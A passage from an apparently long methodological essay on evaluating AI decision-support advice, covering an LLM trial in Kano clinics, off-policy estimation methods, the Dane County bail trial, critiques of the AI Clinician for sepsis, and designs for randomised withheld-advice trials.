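5. With the results in hand, the physician rated both of the health worker's plans without knowing which one came after the LLM's comments.

In the last step, physicians had to judge what would have happened if the patient had received the health worker's plan instead of the physician's. They expressed the harm as healthy time lost, on a scale anchored to known medical errors. For example, failing to treat a child's uncomplicated malaria counted as 11 weeks.

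The study covered 660 visits. Until late February, a software error caused physicians to always see the unassisted plan first, so the researchers analysed ratings from only the 491 later visits. The main results include about 450 of those.

In response to the LLM, the health workers changed the diagnosis for 41% of patients, the tests for 33% and the prescriptions for 54%. In 95% of visits, they said it had helped them provide better care. They reported an LLM error in only 0.5% of visits, so a ledger that relied on users' error reports would have recorded almost no errors. Yet at the end of the study, 10 of 18 agreed that the LLM sometimes made errors. Reporting an error during a visit required a written explanation, which may have discouraged them from doing so.

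The LLM made about 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed 34% of them. Another model, GPT-5, rated 53% of the recommendations as moving the plan closer to the physician's, 35% as moving it further away, and the rest as having no clear direction. The health workers followed 37% of the recommendations rated as moving the plan closer and 34% of those rated as moving it further away, so they did very little to filter out the unhelpful advice.

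The physicians saw little improvement. They found something wrong with 64% of the unassisted plans, and the LLM lowered that share by 0.9 percentage points. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2, which rules out a large improvement. The share of plans with missing medications fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. Estimated healthy time lost averaged 42 days for the unassisted plans and about 6 days less with the LLM, but the margin of error on that difference was 29 days either way, too wide to be informative.

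The laboratory results were also mixed. The LLM led health workers to order fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more tests for the other two conditions. Of the 27 extra anaemia tests and 15 extra urine tests, only one of each was positive. The unassisted plans included an anaemia test for 4 of the 49 patients found to have anaemia, and the assisted plans for 5. The LLM did not significantly reduce wrong treatment for any of the three conditions.

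This comes closer than a silent trial to observing the missing outcome, but nobody carried out either of the health worker's plans. The ratings are estimates by a physician who had examined the patient and may have been inclined to mark down plans that differed from their own. That bias would affect both of the health worker's plans, so it is a bigger problem for the error rates than for the comparison between the plans. The blinding was also imperfect, since physicians who guessed which plan was assisted were right 58% of the time, though adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results. The LLM dates from early 2025 at the latest, so newer models may give better advice.

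### Why reviewers reading notes saw more improvement

The researchers also gave the plans for 59 patients to three academic doctors in Kano, two of whom reviewed each case. The researchers picked cases in which the on-site physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two versions, so the 59 were not a random sample. The table compares the two groups' ratings of the same patients.

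| | Academic reviewers: without LLM | With LLM | On-site physicians: without LLM | With LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | 63% | 48% | 93% | 90% |
| Plans risking long-term harm | 20% | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Plans rated less harmful than the other version | 13% | 38% | 41% | 34% |

All three changes in the academics' ratings were statistically significant, but none of the changes in the physicians' ratings were. With only 59 patients, the physicians' ratings are compatible with a fall in errors of up to 13 points, so the two groups may differ less than they appear to in the table. But the groups agreed on whether a plan risked short-term harm barely more often than they would by chance, with κ values of 0.03 and 0.06.

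One possible explanation is that written notes leave things out. If a health worker never asks about a symptom, the note will not include it, and neither the LLM nor a later reader can take it into account. The LLM can then make the note more complete and consistent without making the plan better for the patient. To test part of this, the researchers replaced the health workers' observations with the physicians' and ran the LLM again. Its advice on laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that went against the physician's plan.

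The academics also had the physician's notes and all the test results, so missing information cannot fully explain the disagreement. When the researchers read through the cases, it seemed to come mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM advised health workers to do more about the condition, and the academics valued this advice more than the physicians did. The LLM's prompt described high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease, yet the sample reply in the paper starts with high blood pressure.

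The academics may have been right, since they had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. But the physicians had met the patients, and may have concluded that they had not come about their blood pressure or were unlikely to keep up the treatment. The study does not show which group was right, because nobody followed the patients long enough to see who benefited.

Many ledgers will depend on chart review because it is cheap and works on old cases. Abaluck and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies of LLM support in live clinics, one of them in Kenya, and both relied on chart review. People who keep such a ledger should label its results as reviewers' opinions of the plans and list them separately from observed outcomes. They should also check a random sample of cases against evidence from outside the notes, such as a second examination or a test offered to every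 eligible patient. In Kano, physicians had ordered an anaemia test for only 4 of the 49 patients who turned out to have the condition, so without the extra testing a reviewer would have had no result for the other 45.

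## Estimating the result of advice that was not taken

The physicians in Kano judged what would have happened under plans that nobody carried out. An analyst can also estimate missing outcomes from the cases in which users followed the advice, but must always assume something about the cases in which they did not. Weak assumptions give a range of estimates, and stronger ones narrow it to a single figure.

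The invented hospital from the first section shows the difference. Its doctors followed the AI's advice for 700 patients, 38 of whom had bad outcomes, and overrode it for 300, 43 of whom had bad outcomes. The hospital wants to know how many of the 1,000 would have had bad outcomes if doctors had always followed the advice.

### Bounds

The 38 bad outcomes among the 700 would still have happened. Nobody knows how the other 300 patients would have fared on the advice. At best none would have had a bad outcome and at worst all of them would, so the total lies between 38 and 338 per 1,000. These are the bounds, the lowest and highest values that the data allow. If F = 1 when the doctor followed the advice and Y = 1 when the outcome was bad, then:

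P(Y = 1, F = 1) ≤ rate if everyone followed ≤ P(Y = 1, F = 1) + P(F = 0)

The gap between the bounds always equals the override rate, here 30%, so it would be just as wide in a ledger with a million patients and the same override rate.

The only assumption is that the 700 patients would have had the same outcomes if doctors had followed the advice for everyone else too. That may be false if the advice sends patients to intensive care, because following it every time might fill the beds.

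Bounds this wide cannot show whether the advice is better than what the doctors did. The actual total of 81 always falls inside them, because the real outcomes of the 300 patients also lie between all good and all bad. But the bounds can rule out some claims, such as a supplier's promise that full compliance would cut bad outcomes to 20 per 1,000, since 38 patients had bad outcomes when doctors did follow the advice.

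Modest assumptions can narrow the range. Suppose the doctors tended to override the advice for sicker patients, so that those 300 would have done at least as badly on the advice as the other 700. The followed group had a 5.4% rate of bad outcomes, so the 300 would add at least 16 and raise the lower bound to 54. If clinicians also agree that no more than half of the 300 could have had bad outcomes, the upper bound falls to 188. A reader who rejects either assumption can use the wider range.

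### Weighting

Inverse probability weighting gives a single figure by letting followed cases stand in for similar overridden ones. The hospital's doctors followed the advice for 600 of 700 mildly ill patients, so each of the 600 counts as 700/600, or about 1.17 patients. They followed it for only 100 of 300 severely ill patients, so each of those counts as three. In general:

Estimate = (1/n) × Σ FᵢYᵢ / p(Xᵢ)

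Here n is the number of cases, Xᵢ is what the ledger records about case i, and p(Xᵢ) is the chance that the doctor follows the advice in a case like that. The followed group had 18 bad outcomes among mild cases and 20 among severe ones, which gives 18 × 700/600 + 20 × 300/100 = 21 + 60 = 81 bad outcomes per 1,000 cases. This equals the observed rate, so always following the advice would not have changed it. That is correct because the example assumed that the advice had no effect.

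Weighting also reveals harm that is not visible in the raw comparison. Suppose following the advice raised every patient's risk by half. Among patients for whom the advice was followed, there would be 27 bad outcomes in mild cases and 30 in severe ones. Adding the 43 among patients for whom it was overridden, the hospital would record 100. The weighted estimate for full compliance is 27 × 700/600 + 30 × 300/100 = 121.5, so following the advice every time would have added about 21 bad outcomes.

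This method increases uncertainty. The estimate of 81 has a 95% margin of error of about 25 either way, mostly because 100 severe cases represent 300.

### Modelling the outcome, and doing both

Another approach is to predict the missing outcomes. The analyst uses the cases where the advice was followed to estimate how risk depends on the recorded details, then applies that estimate to every patient. In the example, the estimated risk would be 3% for mild cases and 20% for severe ones, giving a prediction of 700 × 0.03 + 300 × 0.20 = 81 bad outcomes.

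The two methods must agree when there are only two kinds of patient, but they can diverge when each patient has dozens of measurements. An outcome model usually gives steadier estimates because no single case carries a huge weight. But it will also produce a confident prediction for a kind of patient for whom the advice was never followed.

A doubly robust estimate combines the two. It starts with the model's prediction for every patient, then uses the weighted errors in the followed cases to correct it:

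Estimate = (1/n) × Σ [m(Xᵢ) + Fᵢ(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) / p(Xᵢ)]

The new term m(Xᵢ) is the predicted risk if the doctor follows the advice. The estimate is right, apart from chance, if either the predictions or the weights are right. We can show this in the example by ignoring severity in the predictions, the weights, or both.

| Predicted risk | Weights | Estimate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for mild and severe | Correct for mild and severe | 81 |
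| 5.4% for everyone | Correct for mild and severe | 81 |
| Correct for mild and severe | The same for everyone | 81 |
| 5.4% for everyone | The same for everyone | 54 |

In the second row, the crude model predicts only 54 bad outcomes. Adding the weighted errors lowers that estimate by 17 for the mild cases, whose risk the model had overstated, and raises it by about 44 for the severe ones. In the last row, nothing corrects the mistake. Combining the methods therefore protects against a badly specified model, but it can't make up for a detail missing from both.

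### How the assumptions fail

All three methods assume that whenever a doctor's reason for overriding the advice also affected the outcome, the reason was recorded. This assumption would have failed for Adam Hart's refusal to give fluids in Henderson if the ledger had left out the patient's dialysis catheter. An analyst would then have compared the patient with others who had low blood pressure and working kidneys.

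The error can be large. Suppose the 200 severe patients whose doctors overrode the advice had an unrecorded condition that would have raised their risk from 20% to 30% if the advice had been followed. Full compliance would then have led to 101 bad outcomes, 20 of which the doctors prevented, but every method above would still give 81. No test on the ledger's data can rule this out, because the data would be the same either way.

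The methods also need overlap, meaning that in every kind of case, doctors follow the advice at least some of the time. If they never followed it for severe patients, the analyst would have no outcomes to weight up for that group. The analyst could then report an estimate for mild patients only, or add bounds for the severe patients to the 21 bad outcomes expected among mild patients, giving a range of 21 to 321.

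Meeting one of these requirements makes the other harder to meet. Recording more of what the doctor noticed makes hidden reasons less likely, but it also splits patients into narrower groups, and in some of those groups every doctor may have made the same choice.

An analyst can check overlap by listing the estimated chances of following the advice and looking for values near zero. Overlap can also be summarized by the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight on each followed case. This is the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative. In the example, the 700 followed cases have an effective sample size of 583. If doctors had followed the advice for only 3 of the 300 severe patients, each of the three would represent 100 patients, and the effective sample size of all 603 followed cases would fall to 32. One more death among those three would raise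 the estimate by 100 deaths per 1,000 patients.

### How strong a hidden reason would have to be

An analyst who cannot rule out hidden reasons can at least work out how strong they would have to be to overturn the result. In the version of the example where the advice does harm, the 300 overridden patients had 43 bad outcomes and would have had an estimated 64.5 if the advice had been followed, or 1.5 times as many. That estimated harm would disappear if these patients were really at one-third lower risk than similar-looking patients for whom the advice was followed.

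A single hidden factor would have to be quite strong to explain away the difference. Epidemiologists measure how strong with the E-value, R + √(R(R − 1)), where R is the ratio to explain away. For a ratio of 1.5, the E-value is about 2.4. If a hidden factor multiplied the risk of a bad outcome by 2.4, it would also have to be at least 2.4 times as common among patients for whom the advice was followed as among the others. If either association were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

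Someone who knows the hospital then has to decide whether such a factor is plausible. Here it would mean that doctors overrode the advice for patients who were healthier than the data showed. Doctors more often depart from a protocol because something worries them, and in that case the true harm would be larger than the estimate. The analyst should repeat the calculation for the end of the margin of error nearest to no effect, since a much weaker factor may be enough to explain an effect of that size.

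### The bail trial

Showing the advice in only some cases, chosen at random, removes much of the guesswork, and the Dane County bail trial did this. The trial's advice came from a formula that uses the Public Safety Assessment, which scores an arrestee's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. The scores depend on age and criminal history, but not on race or gender. The counts below show how often the judge agreed with the formula in the trial's 1,891 cases.

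| Formula's recommendation | Judge's decision | Advice hidden (943 cases) | Advice shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail | Release | 195 | 162 |
| Release | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |

Ben-Michael and colleagues judge each decision by what the arrestee would do if released on a signature. A false negative is the release of someone who then commits a new crime. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have committed one if released. The court can observe false negatives, but it can't tell false positives from true positives, the people given cash bail who would have committed a crime if released. Researchers therefore can't use the trial to count the judge's wrong decisions in either group.

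It can still show the difference between the groups. Call an arrestee harmless if they would commit no new crime after release. Each group's harmless arrestees consist of those the judge released (T), whom the court can count, and those who got cash bail (F), whom it cannot. Chance decided which cases went into which group, so the total share of harmless arrestees is the same in both, apart from random variation. With 1 for the group where the judge saw the advice and 0 for the other:

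T₁ + F₁ = T₀ + F₀, and therefore F₁ − F₀ = T₀ − T₁

If the judge releases three fewer harmless people per hundred after seeing the advice, three more harmless people per hundred must be getting cash bail, and we can calculate this without knowing who they are. The change in true positives follows from the change in false negatives in the same way. The journal article prints the second equation with its right-hand side reversed. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues give the correct version in the section on generic loss functions of *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

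The argument works even if the judge's reasons aren't on record, which is its main advantage over weighting the judge's decisions. It assumes that the advice affects arrestees only through the judge's decision, so arrestees must not learn whether the judge saw it. Advice in one case also must not influence the judge's decision in another. To make that more plausible, the researchers used only first arrests.

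Each released person scores 1 if they commit a new crime and −1 if they do not, and everyone given cash bail scores 0. The difference between the two groups' average scores is the change in the rate of wrong decisions. Someone who thinks a false positive is half as bad as a false negative can use −0.5 in place of −1.

### What the trial found

The journal article shows most of its estimates only in charts, but Shin's *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* gives figures for several of those on new crimes. Showing the advice raised the rate of wrong decisions by an estimated 4.2 percentage points, with false negatives up 1.8 points and false positives up 2.4. The standard error on the total is 3.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval is from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 11.

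The article describes the rate of wrong decisions as unchanged, which is a little too reassuring. The data rule out a large improvement but are consistent with no effect or considerable harm. The judge released almost the same share of arrestees in both groups, 74.8% without the advice and 74.4% with it, so any difference in the error rate came mainly from which people the judge released.

These figures come from a doubly robust estimate that uses the known probability of seeing the advice, which was one half. A plain difference in averages also gives 4.2 points, with almost the same standard error. The adjustment made little difference because random assignment had already made the groups similar.

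### Why the formula alone gets only a range

The trial had no group in which the formula made the decisions. But anyone can compute the formula's recommendation for every case and compare it with the judge's decision. When the formula and the judge agree, they are both right or both wrong, so these cases cancel out of the comparison. When the formula recommended cash bail and the judge released the person, the court saw what happened after the release.

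That leaves the people given cash bail against the formula's advice, 89 of the 943 whose judge decided without seeing it. Following the formula would have avoided 89 false positives if none of these people would have committed crimes when released, and added 89 false negatives if all of them would have. Without more information, the difference in each type of error could lie anywhere in a range 9.4 percentage points wide. The simple bounds in the paper's first version, from March 2024, have this width. Ben-Michael and colleagues also explain there that they did not assume the judge had no unrecorded reasons, because a judge may know things about an arrestee that researchers do not.

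The published bounds are tighter because they use both groups. People for whom the formula recommends release are equally common in each group and equally likely to be harmless. If the judge released more of them in one group, their behaviour narrows the range of possible outcomes for similar people in the other. Combining this comparison with arrestees' recorded characteristics cuts the width of the bounds to 6 points. The table shows how the formula's error rates would differ from the judge's, in percentage points.

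| Type of error | Formula compared with judge alone | Formula compared with judge who saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | +6.7 to +12.7 | +4.2 to +10.2 |
| False negatives | −4.0 to +2.0 | −5.8 to +0.2 |
| All wrong decisions | +2.7 to +14.7 | −1.6 to +10.4 |

Some of these bounds exclude zero, unlike the hospital's. The hospital never learns how an overridden patient would have fared on the advice, but each time the judge released someone against the formula's advice, the court learns whether that advice was too harsh. There were 195 such cases in the group without advice, more than twice the 89 unknown cases.

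The ranges leave out random error. When it is included, the formula still has significantly more false positives than the judge alone, but not significantly more wrong decisions overall if both errors count equally. The judge does significantly better overall only if a false positive counts at least 1.78 times as much as a false negative. In an October 2024 version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues put that threshold at 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crimes. They tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the formula was significantly better. So there is good evidence that the formula is harsher than the judge, but whether it is worse overall depends partly on how much weight one gives to avoiding unnecessary bail.

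Researchers can use the same data to test a system that did not exist when the trial began. They gave Llama 3, an open language model, each arrestee's details and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It had substantially more false positives than the judge, overall and in every subgroup by race and sex, while its false negatives generally did not differ significantly. The 2024 version also found that Llama 3 made more wrong decisions overall. Shin's page includes the code for this comparison but no figures.

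That result applies to one old model and one prompt. The prompt named three risks that justified cash bail but only one, unnecessary incarceration, that justified release, which may have made the model harsher. The model also received only the details used by the risk assessment, while the judge could use anything that came up at the hearing. The exercise is useful for a ledger because it needed no new trial. An organisation that keeps the original inputs can run next year's model on this year's cases and calculate the same bounds.

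The researchers also looked for cases in which the judge should follow the formula. They recommended this only where the formula would do better even at the unfavourable end of the bounds. The resulting rule covers only arrestees who have fairly high scores for missing court and new crime and are also flagged for violence. It cuts wrong decisions by only 0.4 percentage points across all cases, and even that may be an overestimate, because it comes from the same cases the researchers used to choose the rule.

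The study's definition of a wrong decision is also open to question. It treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime if released on a signature, even if they would pay the bail and commit the crime anyway. Counting only crimes that bail would prevent would require stronger assumptions. And the interim data cover only about 40% of the cases in the full trial.

### The AI Clinician

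Without random assignment, off-policy evaluation can greatly overestimate the benefit of following a system's advice. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, a system for treating sepsis that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. Every four hours, it recommended a dose of intravenous fluids and a dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It learned from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care admissions which doses tended to precede survival.

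No patient in the study was treated on the AI system's advice. The researchers used weighting to estimate how patients would have fared if doctors had followed it, and concluded that the system's choices were reliably better on average than the doctors'. They also tested the system on about 79,000 admissions to other American hospitals and found that mortality was lowest when the doses patients received matched its recommendations.

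The second finding has the same weakness as comparing followed with overridden advice. The sickest patients often need unusually large doses, so their treatment will differ most from a rule that recommends moderate ones. They will also die most often, however good the rule is. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) warned in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that differences between patients can make such comparisons misleading.

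The weighted estimate has a different problem, which is that sepsis treatment is a series of decisions. The weight on a patient is the product of a ratio for each one:

w = Πₜ [chance that the rule chooses the dose given at time t / chance that doctors choose it]

Suppose a rule always recommends a single dose and doctors choose that dose half the time. Over ten decisions, only one patient in 1,024 would receive the recommended treatment throughout. In a database of 17,000 patients, that is about 17 people, each representing more than a thousand others. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), by Gottesman and colleagues, including several of the AI Clinician's developers, makes this point about effective sample size. It also asks whether such systems have access to everything that influenced the doctors' decisions.

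In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" Learn Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care?*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) examined the doses the system recommended for individual patients and disputed that it had learned optimal strategies. Anyone keeping a shadow ledger can do a similar check. If a rule looks much better than the doctors, clinicians should read some of the cases in which it disagrees with them, starting with those that carry the most weight in the estimate.

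Later studies tested other aspects of the system. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues defined four kinds of hazardous decision and looked for them in old records. The AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors had made in three of the four categories, and there was no significant difference in the fourth. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues showed 24 intensive-care clinicians recommendations from a version of the system as they worked through past cases. The clinicians often accepted only part of a recommendation. The first study is mildly encouraging about safety and the second is informative about how doctors would use the advice, but neither tested the original claim that the advice saves lives.

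Joshi and colleagues nevertheless want more developers of medical AI to use off-policy evaluation before they run a trial, and regret that so few know the methods. They add that developers must check how sensitive the results are to assumptions that may not hold. Choosing what to test in a trial seems the right role for off-policy evaluation. A hospital with five candidate systems can use old records to decide which one to test in a silent trial, and later with a withheld-advice group. If the effective sample size is 17, the hospital should not use those records to decide how to treat patients.

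## Crediting outcomes when users follow only part of the advice

Comparing users who see the advice with a group from whom it is withheld measures the effect of seeing the advice, whether or not users act on it. Good advice that doctors mostly ignore can therefore produce the same small improvement in average outcomes as weak advice that they always follow. To tell these cases apart, a ledger has to separate the effect of following the advice from the effect of offering it.

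### Three effects

The *offer effect* is the average change in outcomes from showing the advice, whether or not users follow it. Statisticians call it the intention-to-treat effect. A hospital deciding whether to keep a system as it is should use this figure, because it includes cases where doctors ignore the advice.

The *following effect*, or complier average effect, is the average change in outcomes among cases where showing the advice changed the decision. It helps explain a disappointing offer effect. If the following effect is large, the advice is good but too few people act on it, so training or a clearer screen may help. If it is close to zero, making the advice more persuasive would do little to improve outcomes. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) similarly argues that a trial sometimes finds no benefit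 only because the tool delivers its help badly.

The *effect if everyone complied* is how much outcomes would change if every user always took the recommended action. It is the hardest of the three to estimate, but an organisation needs to know it before making the advice compulsory or letting software act alone.

### Working out the following effect

In a hypothetical example, a hospital's software recommends a particular treatment in 10,000 cases. It shows the advice in 5,000 of them, chosen at random, and withholds it in the rest.

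| | Advice shown | Advice withheld | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor gave the recommended treatment | 3,000 (60%) | 1,000 (20%) | +40 points |
| Bad outcomes | 400 (8.0%) | 460 (9.2%) | −1.2 points |

The effect of offering the advice is −1.2 percentage points. To find the effect of following it, the analyst has to consider how each doctor would have acted with and without the advice.

| Type of case | Without the advice | With the advice | Cases per 5,000 |
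|---|---|---|---|
| Would act as advised anyway | Treatment given | Treatment given | 1,000 |
| Acts as advised only when advised | Not given | Treatment given | 2,000 |
| Never acts as advised | Not given | Not given | 2,000 |
| Does the opposite | Treatment given | Not given | 0 (assumed) |

The four rows classify cases rather than doctors, since the same doctor may accept advice about one patient and refuse it about the next. Nobody can tell which row an individual case belongs in, because each case is seen either with the advice or without it. But random selection makes the two groups alike on average, so the analyst can work out how many cases are of each type. Doctors gave the treatment in 20% of cases without the advice and 60% with it, so the advice changed the decision in about 40% of cases.

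In the other 60%, the doctor did the same thing either way, and showing the advice should have made no difference to the patient. All 60 of the avoided bad outcomes must therefore come from the 2,000 cases where the decision changed, which is three per hundred:

Following effect = offer effect / change in the share taking the action = −1.2 / 0.40 = −3.0 points

This is an instrumental-variable estimate. The random choice to show the advice is the instrument, meaning something that shifts the decision but has no other connection with the outcome.

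The estimate is imprecise. The effect of offering the advice has a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 points, which grows to 2.7 points when divided by 0.40, so the effect of following the advice could be from about −0.3 to −5.7 points. The hospital has reasonable evidence that the advice helps, but can't tell whether it prevents one bad outcome in every 17 or so changed decisions or one in several hundred.

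The estimate becomes less precise when the advice changes fewer decisions. In the Dane County bail trial, seeing the advice raised the judge's agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points, and the estimated change in wrong decisions was 4.2 points, with a standard error of 3.6. Dividing the second figure by the first puts the effect of following the advice at 75 points, with an interval of roughly −50 to +200. The true effect must lie between −100 and +100, so this interval is too wide to be useful.

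The hypothetical hospital's log would list 3,000 cases as "followed", but in 1,000 of them the doctor would have given the treatment anyway. Crediting the advice with all 3,000 would overstate its influence by half.

The hospital also can't assume that the effect of following the advice is the same for everyone. Suppose half of the patients are severely ill, and the advice raises the share treated by 70 percentage points among mild cases but only 10 among severe ones. Seven-eighths of the changed decisions would then concern mild cases, so the −3.0 would be very weak evidence about severe ones.

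The same problem arises with compulsory advice. If the 2,000 patients whose doctors always refuse the treatment would benefit as much as the others, full compliance would cut bad outcomes from 9.2% to 6.8%. If the doctors refuse because of information the software lacks, full compliance could do harm. The trial provides no evidence about treating those patients, so the hospital would need weighting or bounds to estimate the effect.

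Companies can apply the same calculation when people use a tool to varying degrees. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment at Alibaba in which randomly chosen customer-service agents got access to an AI assistant. The researchers first estimated the effect of access, then used access as the instrument to estimate the effect of use. The second estimate applies to agents who used the assistant more because they got access.

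### How the calculation goes wrong

The division is valid only if the advice affects outcomes solely through the recorded decision. An alert might distract a nurse from another patient, or a reassuring message might lead a doctor to check on someone less often without changing the prescription. Suppose distraction adds 0.2 points to the rate of bad outcomes. The part of the offer effect that comes from changed prescriptions is then −1.4 points, and the true effect of following the advice is −3.5 points. Dividing by 0.40 multiplies any such side effect by 2.5.

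Recording decisions too coarsely causes the same error. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, many physicians responded to a recommendation by choosing a treatment close to the recommended one. If the log counts only exact matches, it misses those changes, and the calculation credits their results to the exact matches.

The hospital also assumed that no doctor did the opposite of what the software advised. Suppose the advice leads doctors to start the treatment in 45% of cases, where the treatment cuts bad outcomes by 2 points, and to abandon it in 5%, where the treatment would have raised them by 6. The table of results would still show 60% treated with the advice, 20% without it, and an offer effect of −0.9 − 0.3 = −1.2 points, but the estimate of −3.0 would be wrong for both groups.

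McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, consider such reactions unlikely when a system gives sensible advice. In their setup, the system can recommend for an action, recommend against it, or stay silent. This adds another odd type of user, who reverses their decision on seeing any recommendation. They also point out that defiance can be reasonable. If a system recommends hiring bad candidates, a manager who has noticed this should do the opposite.

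Finally, the advice in one case must not affect the next. A doctor who has seen the software recommend a lower dose for twenty patients with weak kidneys may lower it for the twenty-first without being advised to. This makes the two groups more alike and hides some of the benefit. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) shows that a trial can underestimate the effect of advice because of how it assigns cases to judges, even if the same cases get the advice.

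### Running a withheld-advice group

The software should log its advice even when the doctor doesn't see it. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the doctor happened to do what the software advised. The organisation then has to decide whether to randomise by case, clinician or site.

Randomising by case is the easiest and usually the most precise, because it compares each clinician's decisions with their own. Sivaraman and colleagues gave each physician four cases and showed advice on all but one, picked at random. The drawback is that clinicians' habits change as they use a system. Wang and Baiocchi calculated the resulting error for a simple model in which people agree with a system more often the more of its advice they have seen. In a long trial, the error in the estimated gain in correct decisions approaches:

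−(1 − p)(2a − 1)b

Suppose half of the cases have advice (p = 0.5), the advice is right 80% of the time (a = 0.8), and constant exposure raises agreement by 20 points (b = 0.2). The trial then understates the gain by 6 points, because users who see advice only half the time never fully develop the habit of agreeing with it. If users instead grow tired of bad alerts, the trial overstates the gain.

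Withholding the advice in only one case in ten would cut the error in this example from 6 points to 1.2 and deny the advice to fewer patients. But the invented hospital would need about 29,000 cases instead of 10,000 to measure its offer effect with the same precision.

The model does not account for people losing skill. If doctors come to depend on the software, they may do worse in cases where the advice is withheld than they did before it arrived, and the software will look better than it is. Randomising by clinician can reveal this. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some clinicians always have the advice, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered times.

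| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| What does long-term use achieve? | Clinicians who have always had the advice and those who never have |
| What happens on first use? | Clinicians who have just started and those who never have |
| What does getting used to the advice change? | Clinicians who have always had it and those who have just started |
| Do users lose or gain skill? | Clinicians who have just lost it and those who never had it |

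If the advice hurts at first but helps later, clinicians probably need practice before using it on patients. If it helps at first but the benefit fades, they may be trusting it too much or no longer reading it, and interviews can help establish which. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of this kind of assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in users' behaviour.

The staggered design needs a lot of people. In simulations of growing over-reliance where past exposure had a strong influence, it needed more than about 175 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising by case. Where the influence was weak, it needed about 3,700. A hospital with 40 doctors should usually randomise by case and accept some bias.

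Randomising by site makes sense when clinicians share tips or compete for the same beds. It reduces precision even further, because patients at one hospital tend to resemble each other. With m cases per site and a correlation of r between cases at the same site, the effective number of cases is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. If 20 hospitals contribute 500 cases each and r is just 0.01, the 10,000 cases give about as much precision as 1,700 independent ones.

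### What silence tells the user

Users who think the software gives advice only when it has something useful to add may also take its silence as reassurance. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment on how withholding advice on some tasks affects the use of advice on others. One group received advice on all eight of its tasks. The other received it on six and was told that the AI would advise when its input seemed beneficial. The advice was always correct, so its accuracy could not explain any difference in how the groups responded.

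McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2023 study by Noti and Chen in which withholding some of the advice made people rely more on the rest. Withholding advice in one group of cases could therefore raise compliance in the others. The hospital should tell staff that the software hides some advice at random and that they should infer nothing about the patient from a blank screen.

### When withholding is unacceptable

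Withholding advice is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether it helps. An ethics committee should approve the plan, and someone independent should check the results at agreed intervals and be able to stop the trial. The hospital should never withhold drug allergy warnings, and it has to exclude them before the random draw because removing cases afterwards could make the groups differ.

If every user must eventually have the advice, an organisation can randomise when they get it. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), for example, professors in the control group introduced their AI tools one term later than the others.

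Sierra Leone's government did something similar with software that recommends how to divide medicines among health facilities. In *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026) report that 5 of the country's 16 districts, chosen at random, received the software in the second quarter of 2023, and the other 11 received it the following quarter. Officials had already fixed the supplies for those 11, so the software could not improve results in the first 5 by taking medicine from the rest.

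Patients in the first five districts received an estimated 19% more of the medicines and supplies that the software helped to allocate. Planners could override its recommendations but rarely strayed far from them. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap between recommended and actual allocations ranged from 0.89 to 1. The effect of offering the software is therefore probably close to the effect of following its advice. The trial's main weakness is that only five districts got the software first and the rest got it a quarter later, so the trial can't show whether the gain lasted.

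An organisation can also show everyone the advice but randomise how prominent it is or who gets a reminder. The same division then gives the effect of following the advice among people the reminder persuaded. A reminder usually changes few decisions, so the estimate tends to be imprecise. The organisation can also randomise which advice each user gets.

### The Korean pension experiment

Randomising the content of the advice is especially useful when people can follow it partially. For example, an investor told to move half of their savings may move only a fifth. *Pass-through* is the share of the difference between two recommendations that appears in users' final decisions.

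Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, measured how far people follow AI advice in an experiment with 400 employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55, all of whom bore the investment risk of their workplace pensions. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise the split. Participants earned a real bonus of 500 to 30,000 won, based on a simulation of their chosen portfolio.

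Half of the participants saw a bold recommendation from GPT-4 Turbo, with 30% in one very risky product. The other half saw a cautious one from GPT-4o, with 40% in the two safest products. The researchers gave both models the same table of information, asked each one 100 times, and used its most common answer. That answer came up 32 times for GPT-4 Turbo and 16 times for GPT-4o, so asking either model again would usually have produced a different portfolio.

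To measure pass-through, the researchers placed each portfolio on a line between the two recommendations:

Position = (B − C) · (P − C) / |B − C|²

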